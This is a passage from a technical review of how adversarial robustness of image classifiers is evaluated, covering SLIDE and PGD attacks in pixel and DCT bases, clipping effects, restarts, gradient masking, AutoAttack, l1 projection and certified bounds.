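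The predicted rise in loss is γ times the average gradient size over the selected coordinates. This is at most the predicted rise from a pure l1 step of the same size, which is γ times the maximum gradient size. But SLIDE spreads the change over many coordinates, so each moves a short distance and the gradient predicts the actual change in loss more accurately.

Tramèr and Boneh ran both versions for up to 1,000 steps against ordinarily trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and plotted the loss. With a suitable percentile, SLIDE raised the loss far more than the pure step did. It also beat an l1 attack based on Frank-Wolfe, an older optimisation method whose steps shrink as the attack goes on. They suspect that the Frank-Wolfe attack's large early steps left it near a poor local maximum. The comparison is good evidence that SLIDE searches faster, but ordinary classifiers are easy to attack,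 and the ranking could change on classifiers trained to resist attacks.

The percentile also matters when SLIDE supplies the images for adversarial training. With a constant percentile, the classifier overfitted to the attack and did not become robust in general. Tramèr and Boneh therefore drew q at random between 80 and 99.5 for each attack. On CIFAR-10, each step changes about 615 values when q is 80 and about 16 when q is 99.5. They also used 20 steps because they found ten too weak. Maini and colleagues instead draw the number of coordinates at random between 5 and 20 and divide the step equally among them. In their experiments, this randomness reduced gradient masking, where a classifier seems robust only because the attack cannot find a useful direction from its gradients.

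### Taking the steps in DCT coefficients

To attack in the DCT basis, Awasthi and colleagues put two extra layers in front of the network, one that applies the DCT and one that applies its inverse. Both are fixed linear operations with nothing to train. Without a perturbation they cancel, and the network's output is exactly what it was before. The attacker adds the perturbation between them. If O is the matrix that turns pixels into coefficients, as before, and u is the change to the coefficients, the network receives the image

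$$x'=O^\top(Ox+u)=x+O^\top u.$$

PGD and SLIDE then optimize u as they would a pixel perturbation, applying the radius, step and projection to u.

The attacker now needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each coefficient. Raising coefficient j by a small amount changes pixel i by O_{ji} times that amount. If g is the gradient in pixels, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j}=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial u_j}=\sum_i O_{ji}\,g_i=(Og)_j.$$

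The gradient in coefficients is therefore the DCT of the pixel gradient. An evaluator with a working pixel attack can apply the DCT to its gradient, take the step in coefficients, and transform the result back, without changing the network. The additional computation is small. Awasthi and colleagues report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 7.06 hours against DCT l-infinity and 7.66 hours against pixel l-infinity.

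This shortcut requires an orthonormal DCT. With any other scaling, the gradient must be computed with the transpose of the inverse transform, which no longer equals the DCT. Automatic differentiation through the two layers gives the correct gradient in either case.

The two-pixel gradient (3, 1) shows how the basis changes the attack. Its DCT is (4/√2, 2/√2) = (2.83, 1.41). Both entries are positive, so the l-infinity step in coefficients is (1, 1). The inverse transform turns this into (2/√2, 0) = (1.41, 0) in pixels. An l-infinity attack in pixels would change both pixels by 1. For α = 1, the table gives the steps for all three norms as pixel changes, with the predicted rise in loss in brackets.

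| Norm | Step taken in pixels | Step taken in DCT coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (1, 1) [4] | (1.41, 0) [4.24] |
| l2 | (0.95, 0.32) [3.16] | (0.95, 0.32) [3.16] |
| l1 | (1, 0) [3] | (0.71, 0.71) [2.83] |

The l2 step is the same in both bases for images of any size. Because the transform preserves length, ‖Og‖₂ = ‖g‖₂, and so

$$O^\top\left(\alpha\frac{Og}{\|Og\|_2}\right)=\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

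The l2 projection only rescales the perturbation, so it also has the same effect in both bases. An l2 attack in pixels and one in DCT coefficients therefore produce the same image at every step, apart from rounding errors, if they share a starting point, step sizes and clipping.

### Clipping and the set actually searched

Awasthi and colleagues clip the pixels after the inverse DCT. If an attack clips only at the end, its earlier steps use gradients computed on images with pixel values below 0 or above 1. A perturbation that fools the network before clipping may fail afterwards, so the evaluator must check the predicted label on the clipped image.

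Late clipping can also waste part of the radius, especially on MNIST, where most pixels are black. An l2 attack in coefficients may use much of its radius to darken black pixels, which the final clipping undoes. If half the squared norm went into such changes, clipping would reduce an l2 norm of 1 to 0.71. The pixel attacks in Tramèr and Boneh's code avoid this waste for both l1 and l2. Before each step, they set the gradient to zero for any pixel that is already at its limit and would be pushed past it. An attack in coefficients has no equally simple remedy, because coefficients have no individual limits and changing one alters nearly every pixel.

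On MNIST, classifiers that Awasthi and colleagues trained against all six families had an average robust accuracy of 71.8% against pixel l2 attacks but 84.5% against DCT l2 attacks. The two l2 balls are identical, so the DCT attack must have missed perturbations that the pixel attack found. Late clipping is a plausible cause, but the paper does not report a test of it.

For the other two norms, clipping can instead take the perturbation outside the stated ball. The earlier four-pixel example showed this for DCT l1. For DCT l-infinity, suppose an attack with radius 0.06 brightens three pixels of a 2×2 image by 0.06 and darkens the fourth by 0.06. Each of the four coefficients then changes by 0.06 in absolute value. If the fourth pixel is already black, clipping cancels its change, and the change in the flat coefficient rises to (3 × 0.06)/2 = 0.09.

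An attack with final clipping therefore searches the set

$$\{\operatorname{clip}(x+O^\top u)-x:\ \|u\|\le\varepsilon\},$$

whereas the stated attack family contains only valid images whose final coefficient changes satisfy the limit. The difference affects how to read the result. If some of the successful perturbations lie outside the ball, the measured robust accuracy is no longer an upper bound on the true figure for the stated family. Anyone publishing a DCT l1 or l-infinity result should therefore say which set the attack searched.

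Rescaling the perturbation after clipping keeps it within both limits. The evaluator computes the norm of the clipped perturbation's coefficient changes and, if it exceeds ε, multiplies the whole pixel perturbation by ε divided by that norm. The new image lies on the line between the original and the clipped image, both of which are valid, so its pixels remain between 0 and 1. In the example, the factor is 0.06/0.09 = 2/3. The three brightened pixels now change by 0.04, and the flat coefficient is back at its limit of 0.06. The evaluator then has to check the label again, because the smaller perturbation may no longer fool the classifier.

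### Published settings

Awasthi and colleagues used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, in all their experiments. For l-infinity and l2, they ran 10 steps of PGD during training and 40 during evaluation. For l1, they ran 20 steps of SLIDE during training and 100 during evaluation. They used the same settings in pixels and DCT coefficients, and set the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, this gives the following values.

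| Norm | Radius | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.06 | 10 steps of 0.015 | 40 steps of 0.00375 |
| l2 | 0.1 | 10 steps of 0.025 | 40 steps of 0.00625 |
| l1 | 7.84 | 20 steps of 0.98 | 100 steps of 0.196 |

With the factor of 2.5, the steps can add up to 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the ball (a distance of 2ε) with some left for changes of direction. Running all six attacks once takes 4 × 40 + 2 × 100 = 360 gradient calculations per image, or 3.6 million for the 10,000 test images.

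The paper does not give the SLIDE percentile, which is needed to reproduce the l1 results. The default in Tramèr and Boneh's code is 99, but they picked it at random from a range in their training runs, so a reader cannot safely assume either. Their code sets the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps for l-infinity and l2, but its default SLIDE step has an l1 norm of 1 regardless of the number of steps. In a 100-step evaluation at a radius of 7.84, that is about five times the step Awasthi and colleagues used.

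Maini and colleagues used longer attacks on CIFAR-10. When training on a single family, they took 40 steps for l-infinity and 50 each for l2 and l1, with step sizes of 0.003, 0.05 and 1, each roughly a tenth of the radius. For testing, they increased the steps to 100, 500 and 100. Two robust accuracies for the same family and radius may therefore come from attacks with very different numbers of steps.

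### Confining a pixel attack to chosen frequencies

"DCT attack" can also refer to a different test. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) present DCT-PGD, which restricts the perturbation to selected cosine waves but still measures its size in pixels. The restriction let them test which frequencies a classifier is vulnerable to.

DCT-PGD starts from the ordinary pixel gradient g and applies the DCT. It then multiplies the coefficients by a mask M, which is 1 for the chosen frequencies and 0 for the others, and transforms the result back into pixels. With ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the filtered gradient and the two possible steps are

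$$h=O^\top(M\odot Og),\qquad v_\infty=\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(h),\qquad v_2=\alpha\frac{h}{\|h\|_2}.$$

Here the mask comes after the DCT, as in the general formula that Maiya and colleagues give. Their separate formulas for the two steps put the mask before the DCT, where it would remove pixels instead of frequencies.

The l-infinity experiments with DCT-PGD limited the change to each pixel to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, so every perturbation the attack can produce belongs to the pixel l-infinity family of the same radius. If the mask lets all frequencies through, the filtered gradient h equals g and the attack becomes ordinary pixel PGD. The DCT l-infinity attack of Awasthi and colleagues also uses every frequency, but it limits the change to each coefficient and can change individual pixels by far more than 0.06, so it adds a new family to the evaluation.

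Maiya and colleagues point out that the l-infinity version of DCT-PGD leaks some of the perturbation outside the chosen frequencies, because it takes the sign of the filtered gradient. For example, suppose that the image is a row of four pixels and the mask keeps only the slowest wave, which has the values 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65. The sign operation turns this wave into the step (1, 1, −1, −1), which has DCT coefficients 0, 1.85, 0 and −0.77. The last coefficient belongs to the fastest wave, which the mask excluded, and it accounts for about 15% of the step's squared l2 norm.

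The l2 step only rescales h, so it stays within the selected frequencies. Clipping can still cause leakage outside them with either norm, because it changes only some pixels. Maiya and colleagues kept the sign operation so that their method would work with AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks that does not need a hand-picked step size. Their l-infinity results for a frequency band therefore describe perturbations that lie mostly within that band.

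## Checking that the attacks are strong enough

When an attack fails on an image, either no allowed perturbation flips the label or the attack missed the ones that do. Both cases count toward robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with a stronger set of attacks. They measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10%.

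### Random restarts

PGD increases the loss step by step from its starting point and can stop at a perturbation that has a higher loss than its neighbours but still leaves the predicted label correct. A restart runs the attack again from another random point in the ball. The evaluator counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly in every run, so additional runs can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. With the settings of Awasthi and colleagues, 20 runs of all six attacks take 7,200 gradient calculations per image, compared with 360 for a single run of each.

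The table shows how much this helped. The classifiers come from the paper's multiplicative-weights method, which trains on one family at a time and favours the families with the highest loss. Each classifier uses the average of the weights from the last three training checkpoints.

| Robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, no restarts | CIFAR-10, 20 restarts | MNIST, no restarts | MNIST, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
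| Pixel l-infinity | 39.13 | 37.24 | 66.56 | 60.01 |
| Pixel l2 | 71.27 | 66.94 | 71.77 | 63.47 |
| Pixel l1 | 46.90 | 46.25 | 73.66 | 72.51 |
| DCT l-infinity | 42.27 | 39.93 | 60.32 | 54.81 |
| DCT l2 | 71.24 | 66.98 | 84.46 | 79.50 |
| DCT l1 | 42.96 | 42.52 | 73.13 | 72.51 |
| Union of all six | 36.18 | 34.63 | 35.87 | 28.09 |

Adding restarts to the attack lowers union accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.8 points on MNIST (from 35.87% to 28.09%, a drop of more than a fifth). Awasthi and colleagues put the weaker attack in their main tables and the restarts in a supplement, arguing that their qualitative conclusions stay the same. Their method does still beat the two simpler training schemes they compare it with, but the main tables overstate union accuracy, especially on MNIST.

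Restarts hardly change the l1 rows. Either SLIDE already finds nearly every l1 perturbation that fools the classifier, or all of its runs miss the same ones. We cannot tell which from restarts, because they change only the starting point, not the loss, step rule or projection.

### Comparing searches of the same ball

The pixel l2 and DCT l2 balls are the same, so if the accuracies measured under the two attacks differ, at least one attack missed some adversarial perturbations. Once both attacks have run, this check requires no further runs.

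On CIFAR-10, l2 accuracy is 71.27% under the pixel attack and 71.24% under the DCT attack. On Tiny ImageNet, it is 17.84% under both. On MNIST, it is 71.77% under the pixel attack and 84.46% under the DCT attack, and 20 restarts widen the gap by lowering these values to 63.47% and 79.50%. The true l2 accuracy can be no higher than the lower value, so even with restarts the DCT attack overstates it by at least 16 points, or about 1,600 test images. Awasthi and colleagues do not comment on the gap. The overstatement is an inference from their tables and assumes that their DCT is orthonormal, which would make l2 distances the same in both bases. A scaling error is an unlikely explanation because the two attacks agree closely on two datasets with different image sizes, but late clipping remains plausible.

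Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Without restarts, the two CIFAR-10 values differed by only 0.03 points, yet restarts showed that both attacks were missing perturbations for more than 4% of the test images. The two attacks tend to fail in the same way because l2 steps are identical in the two bases. The test mainly catches errors in the transform, the projection and the clipping. Comparing individual images instead of totals makes it more sensitive, because in the totals an image that only the first attack flips can offset one that only the second attack flips.

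Containment gives a similar check for other pairs. At the MNIST radii, the DCT l1 ball lies inside the pixel l-infinity ball, so the true pixel l-infinity accuracy cannot exceed the measured DCT l1 accuracy. The multiplicative-weights classifiers pass this check, with 60.01% pixel l-infinity accuracy and 72.51% DCT l1 accuracy after restarts. The classifiers that Awasthi and colleagues trained by cycling through the six families in a fixed order fail it. Their measured pixel l-infinity accuracy is 59.60% with restarts, and their DCT l1 accuracy is 36.81%. On at least 22.79% of the images, the l-infinity attack therefore missed successful perturbations inside its ball that the l1 attack found.

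Every perturbation ball, whatever its norm or basis, contains the zero perturbation, so robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy if the evaluator counts originally misclassified images as failures. Yet without restarts, the same group of MNIST classifiers has a mean pixel l-infinity accuracy of 64.40% and a mean natural accuracy of 60.93%. On some images the attack must have turned a wrong label into the right one, and the evaluator counted those images as correct. Including the unperturbed image among the attacks removes this error.

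### Attacks that need no gradients

More restarts do not help against gradient masking, where the gradient itself is useless. Tramèr and Boneh traced a clear case of it in a network that they had trained on MNIST against l-infinity attacks of radius 0.3. The first layer of this network had learned threshold filters, which compute

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(\alpha\,(x-0.3)\big),\qquad \operatorname{ReLU}(t)=\max(t,0),$$

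for a pixel value x and a positive constant α. The output is zero for any pixel value up to 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0, and an l-infinity attack of radius 0.3 cannot lift them past the threshold. Against this attack the filter is a real defence.

An l2 attack of radius 2 can turn four black pixels completely white, and an l1 attack of radius 10 can do the same to ten. These changes are large enough to pass the filter's threshold. But slightly brightening a black pixel leaves the filter's output at zero, so the filter's gradient there is also zero, and PGD gets almost no information about which of several hundred black pixels to change. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around an image and found it flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps.

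Decision-based attacks avoid the problem because they use only the network's predicted label. They start from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The boundary attack makes small random moves to reduce the l2 distance. The pointwise attack resets individual pixels to their original values, so few pixels stay changed. Neither attack keeps the change within a fixed radius, so Tramèr and Boneh discarded any result that ended outside the ball.

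The table below gives their MNIST results on 1,000 test images. The gradient attacks used 100 steps and 40 restarts. In the two "all attacks" columns, an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack in that norm, including one gradient attack per norm that the table leaves out.

| Training | SLIDE (l1) | Pointwise (l1) | All l1 attacks | PGD (l2) | Boundary (l2) | All l2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
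| l-infinity only | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| l1 only | 78.6 | 91.6 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| l2 only | 70.4 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| All three, worst per image | 72.1 | 69.6 | 62.6 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

An attack with less information should do less damage, and it does for the networks trained on l1 or l2 alone. For the l-infinity network, it does more damage by over 50 points, which indicates masking. An evaluator using only PGD would rank this network above the one trained on l2 alone for l2 robustness, at 78.1% against 74.7%, but the real figures are 11.3% and 71.8%.

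The network trained on all three norms is a milder case, but harder to spot because its results look normal. SLIDE and the pointwise attack each leave about 70% of the images correctly labelled, but all the l1 attacks together leave 62.6%, so the attacks must be succeeding on partly different images. Training can even encourage gradient masking, because a loss computed only on gradient-based attacks does not favour real robustness over masking. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the l-infinity network had a lower training loss against gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks.

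Maini and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST when they searched over training settings for two earlier methods of combining the three norms. Nearly all of the resulting networks kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks, and adding the pointwise attack caused most of the drop below that. They again saw threshold filters in the networks that failed. They ran most attacks ten times and recommend restarts especially for decision-based attacks, whose success rose markedly over those runs.

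Natural photographs have far fewer pure black pixels, and on CIFAR-10 the jointly trained network of Tramèr and Boneh shows no gradient masking. Its accuracy is 63.1% against SLIDE and 83.4% against the pointwise attack. Masking can still occur on CIFAR-10, however. Maini and colleagues trained a network on it using l1 PGD, and the network held up reasonably well against that attack, but its accuracy was only 7.9% against all their l1 attacks, including decision-based ones.

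Awasthi and colleagues used only PGD and SLIDE, which both rely on gradients. They trained their MNIST classifiers against l-infinity perturbations of radius 0.4, the kind of training that produces threshold filters, and their l2 and l1 attacks can change individual pixels by much more than 0.4. It is unknown whether those classifiers mask their gradients. Until someone runs a decision-based attack on them, the MNIST union accuracy of 28.09% is best treated as an upper bound, and the true value could be far lower.

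### AutoAttack

It is easy to make mistakes when choosing and tuning a separate set of attacks for every classifier. Croce and Hein therefore designed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. It covers pixel l-infinity and pixel l2, and it addresses two faults they identified in ordinary PGD.

One fault of PGD is its constant step size. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss usually levelled off after a few steps, so a large number of steps was poor evidence of a strong attack. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step run, it checks after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and then more often. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each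 halving, it resumes from the best perturbation so far.

The other fault is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a three-class network gives the correct label a score of 10 and the others 7 and 4. The correct label then has a probability of 0.95, and the gradient is usable. If the network's last layer multiplies every score by 100, no predicted label changes, but the probability is now so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with nearly this problem. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant.

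Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{m-s}{h_1-h_3},$$

where s is the score of the correct label, m is the highest score among the wrong labels, and h₁ and h₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example it equals (7 − 10)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. It becomes positive only when the label is wrong.

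Changing the loss mattered more than changing the step size. Across 43 classifiers trained for l-infinity robustness, the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the new one. For l2, the choice of loss made little difference.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD for 100 steps with cross-entropy, and then with a version of the new loss that targets each of nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes for up to 5,000 queries and needs no gradients, so it can expose gradient masking. Croce and Hein present the set as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it finds every weakness.

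Researchers have largely used it that way. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences that lists each one's AutoAttack accuracy beside its best known accuracy, which allows for other attacks doing better. The same paper describes a program that assembles its own sets of attacks from AutoAttack's components.

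The suite was still in use in July 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and runs it at several l-infinity radii on 1,024 validation images. Samples of this size are common because strong attacks are slow, but they leave an accuracy near 50% uncertain by about three percentage points either way (at 95% confidence). The paper also cites a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to use varied attacks, check that each attack has converged, and use adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks are built around the particular defence, so a fixed suite cannot include them.

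AutoAttack does not cover all six families. Its l2 version covers both l2 families, because the l2 ball is the same in pixels and in the DCT basis. But AutoAttack does not search the DCT l1 or DCT l-infinity balls. The DCT version that Maiya and colleagues built does not search them either, because it restricts the attack to chosen frequencies but still limits the change in pixels. They wanted this version because a hand-picked step size can distort comparisons between frequency bands. The trends they had seen with DCT-PGD held up under the stronger attack.

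An evaluator can fairly easily apply Auto-PGD's step rule and the new loss to DCT coefficients, because both work with any gradient and any projection. Running the standard suite on the coefficients as if they were pixels would not work, because AutoAttack keeps every input value between 0 and 1, and DCT coefficients can be negative or much larger than 1.

### A stronger l1 attack

The l1 norm needed its own suite of attacks. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that SLIDE and the l1 attack of Maini and colleagues cannot reach some of the allowed perturbations. Both attacks project onto the l1 ball first and then clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 (the "box" of the title), which can leave the perturbation much smaller than the radius allows.

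Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the l1 radius is 0.5, and an attack step proposes brightening them by 0.6 and 0.4. The l1 projection subtracts 0.25 from each change, which leaves 0.35 and 0.15. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, because pixel values cannot exceed 1. The final perturbation is (0.1, 0.15), with an l1 norm of 0.25, half of what the attacker may use. The nearest point to the proposed step that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.4), which uses the full 0.5.

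To compute this nearest point, let uᵢ be the proposed change to pixel i and cᵢ the distance that the pixel can still move in that direction. If capping each change at cᵢ already brings the total within ε, as in the example, nothing more is necessary. Otherwise the attacker finds the λ that solves

$$\sum_i\max\big\{0,\;\min(|u_i|-\lambda,\;c_i)\big\}=\varepsilon$$

and gives each pixel a change of the size shown in the sum. The method takes about as long as the ordinary l1 projection. Croce and Hein proved that projecting and then clipping never gives a perturbation with a larger l1 norm than the exact method, and under fairly weak conditions gives a smaller one. The problem is worst for l1 because its radii are large enough to move single pixels across the whole range.

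The box also changes the steepest l1 step, which would otherwise change only one pixel. The attacker now moves the pixel with the largest gradient to its limit, then the pixel with the next largest, and so on until the radius is used up. For pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Croce and Hein calculate that such a step changes at least 18 values on average at a radius of 12, and they find numerically that the average is more than 24. This partly justifies changing many values at once, as SLIDE does. But the right number depends on the image and the gradient, and SLIDE uses the same number every time.

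The l1 version of Auto-PGD adjusts how many input values it changes at each step. On CIFAR-10 it starts with about 614 of the 3,072 values and later changes fewer, based on how many values the best perturbation so far changes. Another variant spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball with three times the target radius and the next 30% in one with twice the radius, then moves to the target ball. It starts in larger balls because the strongest perturbations tend to be on the surface of the target ball, where a search confined to that ball has trouble finding them.

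Croce and Hein ran each attack for 100 steps against two robust networks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Correcting the projection improved SLIDE and Maini and colleagues' attack only slightly, but the new attack did significantly better than both. They concluded that earlier researchers had overestimated the l1 robustness of their own models. They then combined the new attack, run with two different loss functions, with l1 versions of FAB and Square Attack to make l1-AutoAttack.

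This affects the l1 rows of Awasthi and colleagues, which barely changed with restarts. SLIDE uses the same projection and changes the same fixed number of values in every run, so 20 runs share the same weaknesses. The CIFAR-10 figure of 46.25% for pixel l1 is therefore the most likely to fall under a better attack, though no one knows by how much. The exact projection is harder to apply in the DCT basis because it relies on the l1 limit and the box both being defined pixel by pixel, and a limit on DCT coefficients is not.

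### Certificates

Even if every attack fails on an image, a perturbation that fools the classifier may still exist. Only a certificate, which proves that no such perturbation exists within the allowed size, can rule this out. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Both bounds need to come from the same classifier, but in practice they often don't.

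Randomized smoothing, for example, certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of an image and says nothing about the network's answer on the image itself. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the network gives the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then the vote cannot change within an l2 distance of

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

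where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, which is why the guarantee is not quite certain.

The divisor of 30.22 with which Awasthi, Jain and colleagues turned such radii into DCT l-infinity radii on CIFAR-10 depends on the matrix Π that reduces each colour channel to their 200 chosen dimensions. This matrix also discards the part of any perturbation that lies outside those dimensions. The divisor is an upper limit on

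$$\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}=\max_{\|u\|_\infty\le1}\|\Pi u\|_2,$$

the greatest l2 length that can survive Π when no coefficient changes by more than 1. Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable in general. The team therefore wrote an algorithm that returns a value provably at or above it, since a value below it would promise robustness that may not exist.

We can run the conversion backwards to find how large an l2 certificate each CIFAR-10 family in the central experiment would need. For the pixel l1 entry, we use the fact that no pixel can change by more than 1.

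| Family to cover | Certified l2 radius needed |
|---|---|
| l2, radius 0.1, either basis | 0.1 |
| DCT l-infinity, radius 0.06, after the reduction to 200 dimensions | 1.81 |
| Pixel l1, radius 7.84 | 2.8 |
| Pixel l-infinity, radius 0.06 | 3.33 |
| DCT l1, radius 7.84 | 7.84 |

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues certified about 35% of CIFAR-10 test images at an l2 radius of 1.0, with a natural accuracy of about 65%. An l2 certificate of this strength gives a useful lower bound on robustness for the l2 family, but not for the other four families.

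An alternative is to certify robustness in several norms directly. Maini and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Croce and Hein that adds a term to the training loss and gives provable robustness for every lp norm with p ≥ 1, including l1, l2 and l-infinity. Geometry helps explain how one guarantee can cover all these norms. If a classifier is linear around an image, the perturbations that leave its label unchanged form a convex set, so when the set contains an l1 ball and an l-infinity ball, it also contains every point on a straight line between them. On CIFAR-10, an l1 ball of radius 1 contains an l2 ball of radius only 0.018, and an l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 contains one of radius 0.01. Together with the points between them, the two balls contain an l2 ball of radius 0.1.

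Neural networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear, so this argument holds only within the linear region around the image. Tramèr and Boneh suggested extending certified defences to several perturbation types to avoid gradient masking. However, they noted that provable bounds were much weaker than the robustness measured after adversarial training, and they expected the gap to widen with each added type.

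## How robustness differs between norms and between bases

A model trained against one attack family can lose anywhere from a few points of robust accuracy to nearly all of it under attacks from another family. The loss depends on the two families, their radii and the dataset.

### Specialists in pixels and in DCT coefficients

Awasthi and colleagues used PGD to train two kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier, one against pixel l-infinity attacks and one against DCT l-infinity attacks. They then attacked both kinds in both bases. They don't state a radius alongside these results, but their main experiment uses 0.06 in both bases. All figures are percentages, shown with their reported spreads.

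| Trained against | Natural accuracy | Pixel l-infinity attack | DCT l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel l-infinity | 80.24 ± 0.40 | 44.02 ± 1.02 | 27.30 ± 1.44 |
| DCT l-infinity | 74.92 ± 0.61 | 11.80 ± 0.68 | 51.92 ± 0.43 |

Each specialist does much worse in the other basis, and the drop is far larger than the spreads. The comparison lacks an ordinarily trained classifier, so we cannot tell how much of the pixel specialist's 27.30% against DCT attacks comes from its pixel training. An ordinarily trained classifier would almost certainly score close to zero against pixel attacks. Tramèr and Boneh measured 0.0% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 4/255, about a quarter of the 0.06 used here. The DCT specialist's 11.80% is therefore probably a small gain over no adversarial training.

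The pixel specialist loses 16.7 percentage points of robust accuracy when the attack moves from pixels to DCT coefficients, while the DCT specialist loses 40.1 when the attack moves from DCT coefficients to pixels. Much of this difference arises because the DCT attack is easier to resist at this radius. Averaged over the two specialists, robust accuracy is 39.6% against the DCT attack and 27.9% against the pixel attack.

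Comparing the two specialists under the same attack removes this effect. The DCT specialist is 32.2 points behind under the pixel attack, and the pixel specialist is 24.6 points behind under the DCT attack. These gaps differ by 7.6 points, while 40.1 and 16.7 differ by 23.4. The DCT specialist's natural accuracy is also 5.3 points lower, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

The loss gradient helps explain why robustness carries over poorly between bases. Let g be the gradient in pixels and Og its DCT. For a small radius ε, an l-infinity attack raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁ in pixels and by about ε‖Og‖₁ in DCT coefficients. Adversarial training in one basis directly reduces only one of these norms, and the other can stay large.

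Suppose the gradient in one 32×32 channel has an l2 norm of 1. If it is nonzero at only one pixel, its l1 norm is 1 in pixels and about 26.5 in the DCT basis. If it is a single cosine wave, its l1 norm is 1 in the DCT basis and between 26 and 32 in pixels. A classifier with either gradient would be hard to attack in one basis and easy to attack in the other.

This argument applies almost equally to both bases, so it does not explain why the DCT attack is easier to resist. The difference must come from the images, what networks learn from them, or the quality of the attacks.

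### Frequencies that matter on each dataset

Maiya and colleagues measured which cosine waves affect a classifier most. They computed the gradient of the network's highest score with respect to the perturbation, applied the DCT to it, and averaged the result over the validation images. They did this for CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The adversarial training used pixel l-infinity attacks at the radii given earlier for DCT-PGD.

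On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network is most sensitive to high frequencies, and adversarial training shifts its sensitivity towards low frequencies. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, the ordinary networks are already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrates their sensitivity there even more.

The team found the same pattern when they tested it directly by restricting DCT-PGD to one frequency at a time and measuring the remaining accuracy. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks lowered accuracy most for the ordinary network, and low-frequency attacks did so for the adversarially trained one. On the two larger datasets, adversarial training improved robustness at every frequency but left the ranking of frequencies much the same.

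These results contradict a common belief that adversarial perturbations are essentially high-frequency noise. Maiya and colleagues trace the belief to the early success of defences that blur images or compress them as JPEGs, but researchers had tested most of these defences only on CIFAR-10. The low-frequency attack by Guo and colleagues, described earlier, succeeded on large photographs, which fits the newer account.

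CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller than ImageNet photographs, which could have caused the difference. The team checked this by shrinking the images from the other two datasets and retraining, and concluded that the dataset itself was responsible. The pattern also held for another network, VGG-16, and for l2 attacks. The unequal radii still weaken the comparison, since the l-infinity radius for CIFAR-10 was twice that for the other datasets.

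Another experiment tested how much learning the labels depends on each frequency band. The team divided the spectrum into four equal bands, trained networks on images with part of one band randomly deleted, and tested them on intact images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest band made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 classifiers can therefore learn from fine detail that classifiers on the other datasets hardly use.

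Robustness can also be specific to certain frequencies. Maiya and colleagues trained 64 networks per dataset, each against perturbations at one frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency. The networks did well at the frequency they had trained on. Those trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, broader than for those trained on low frequencies.

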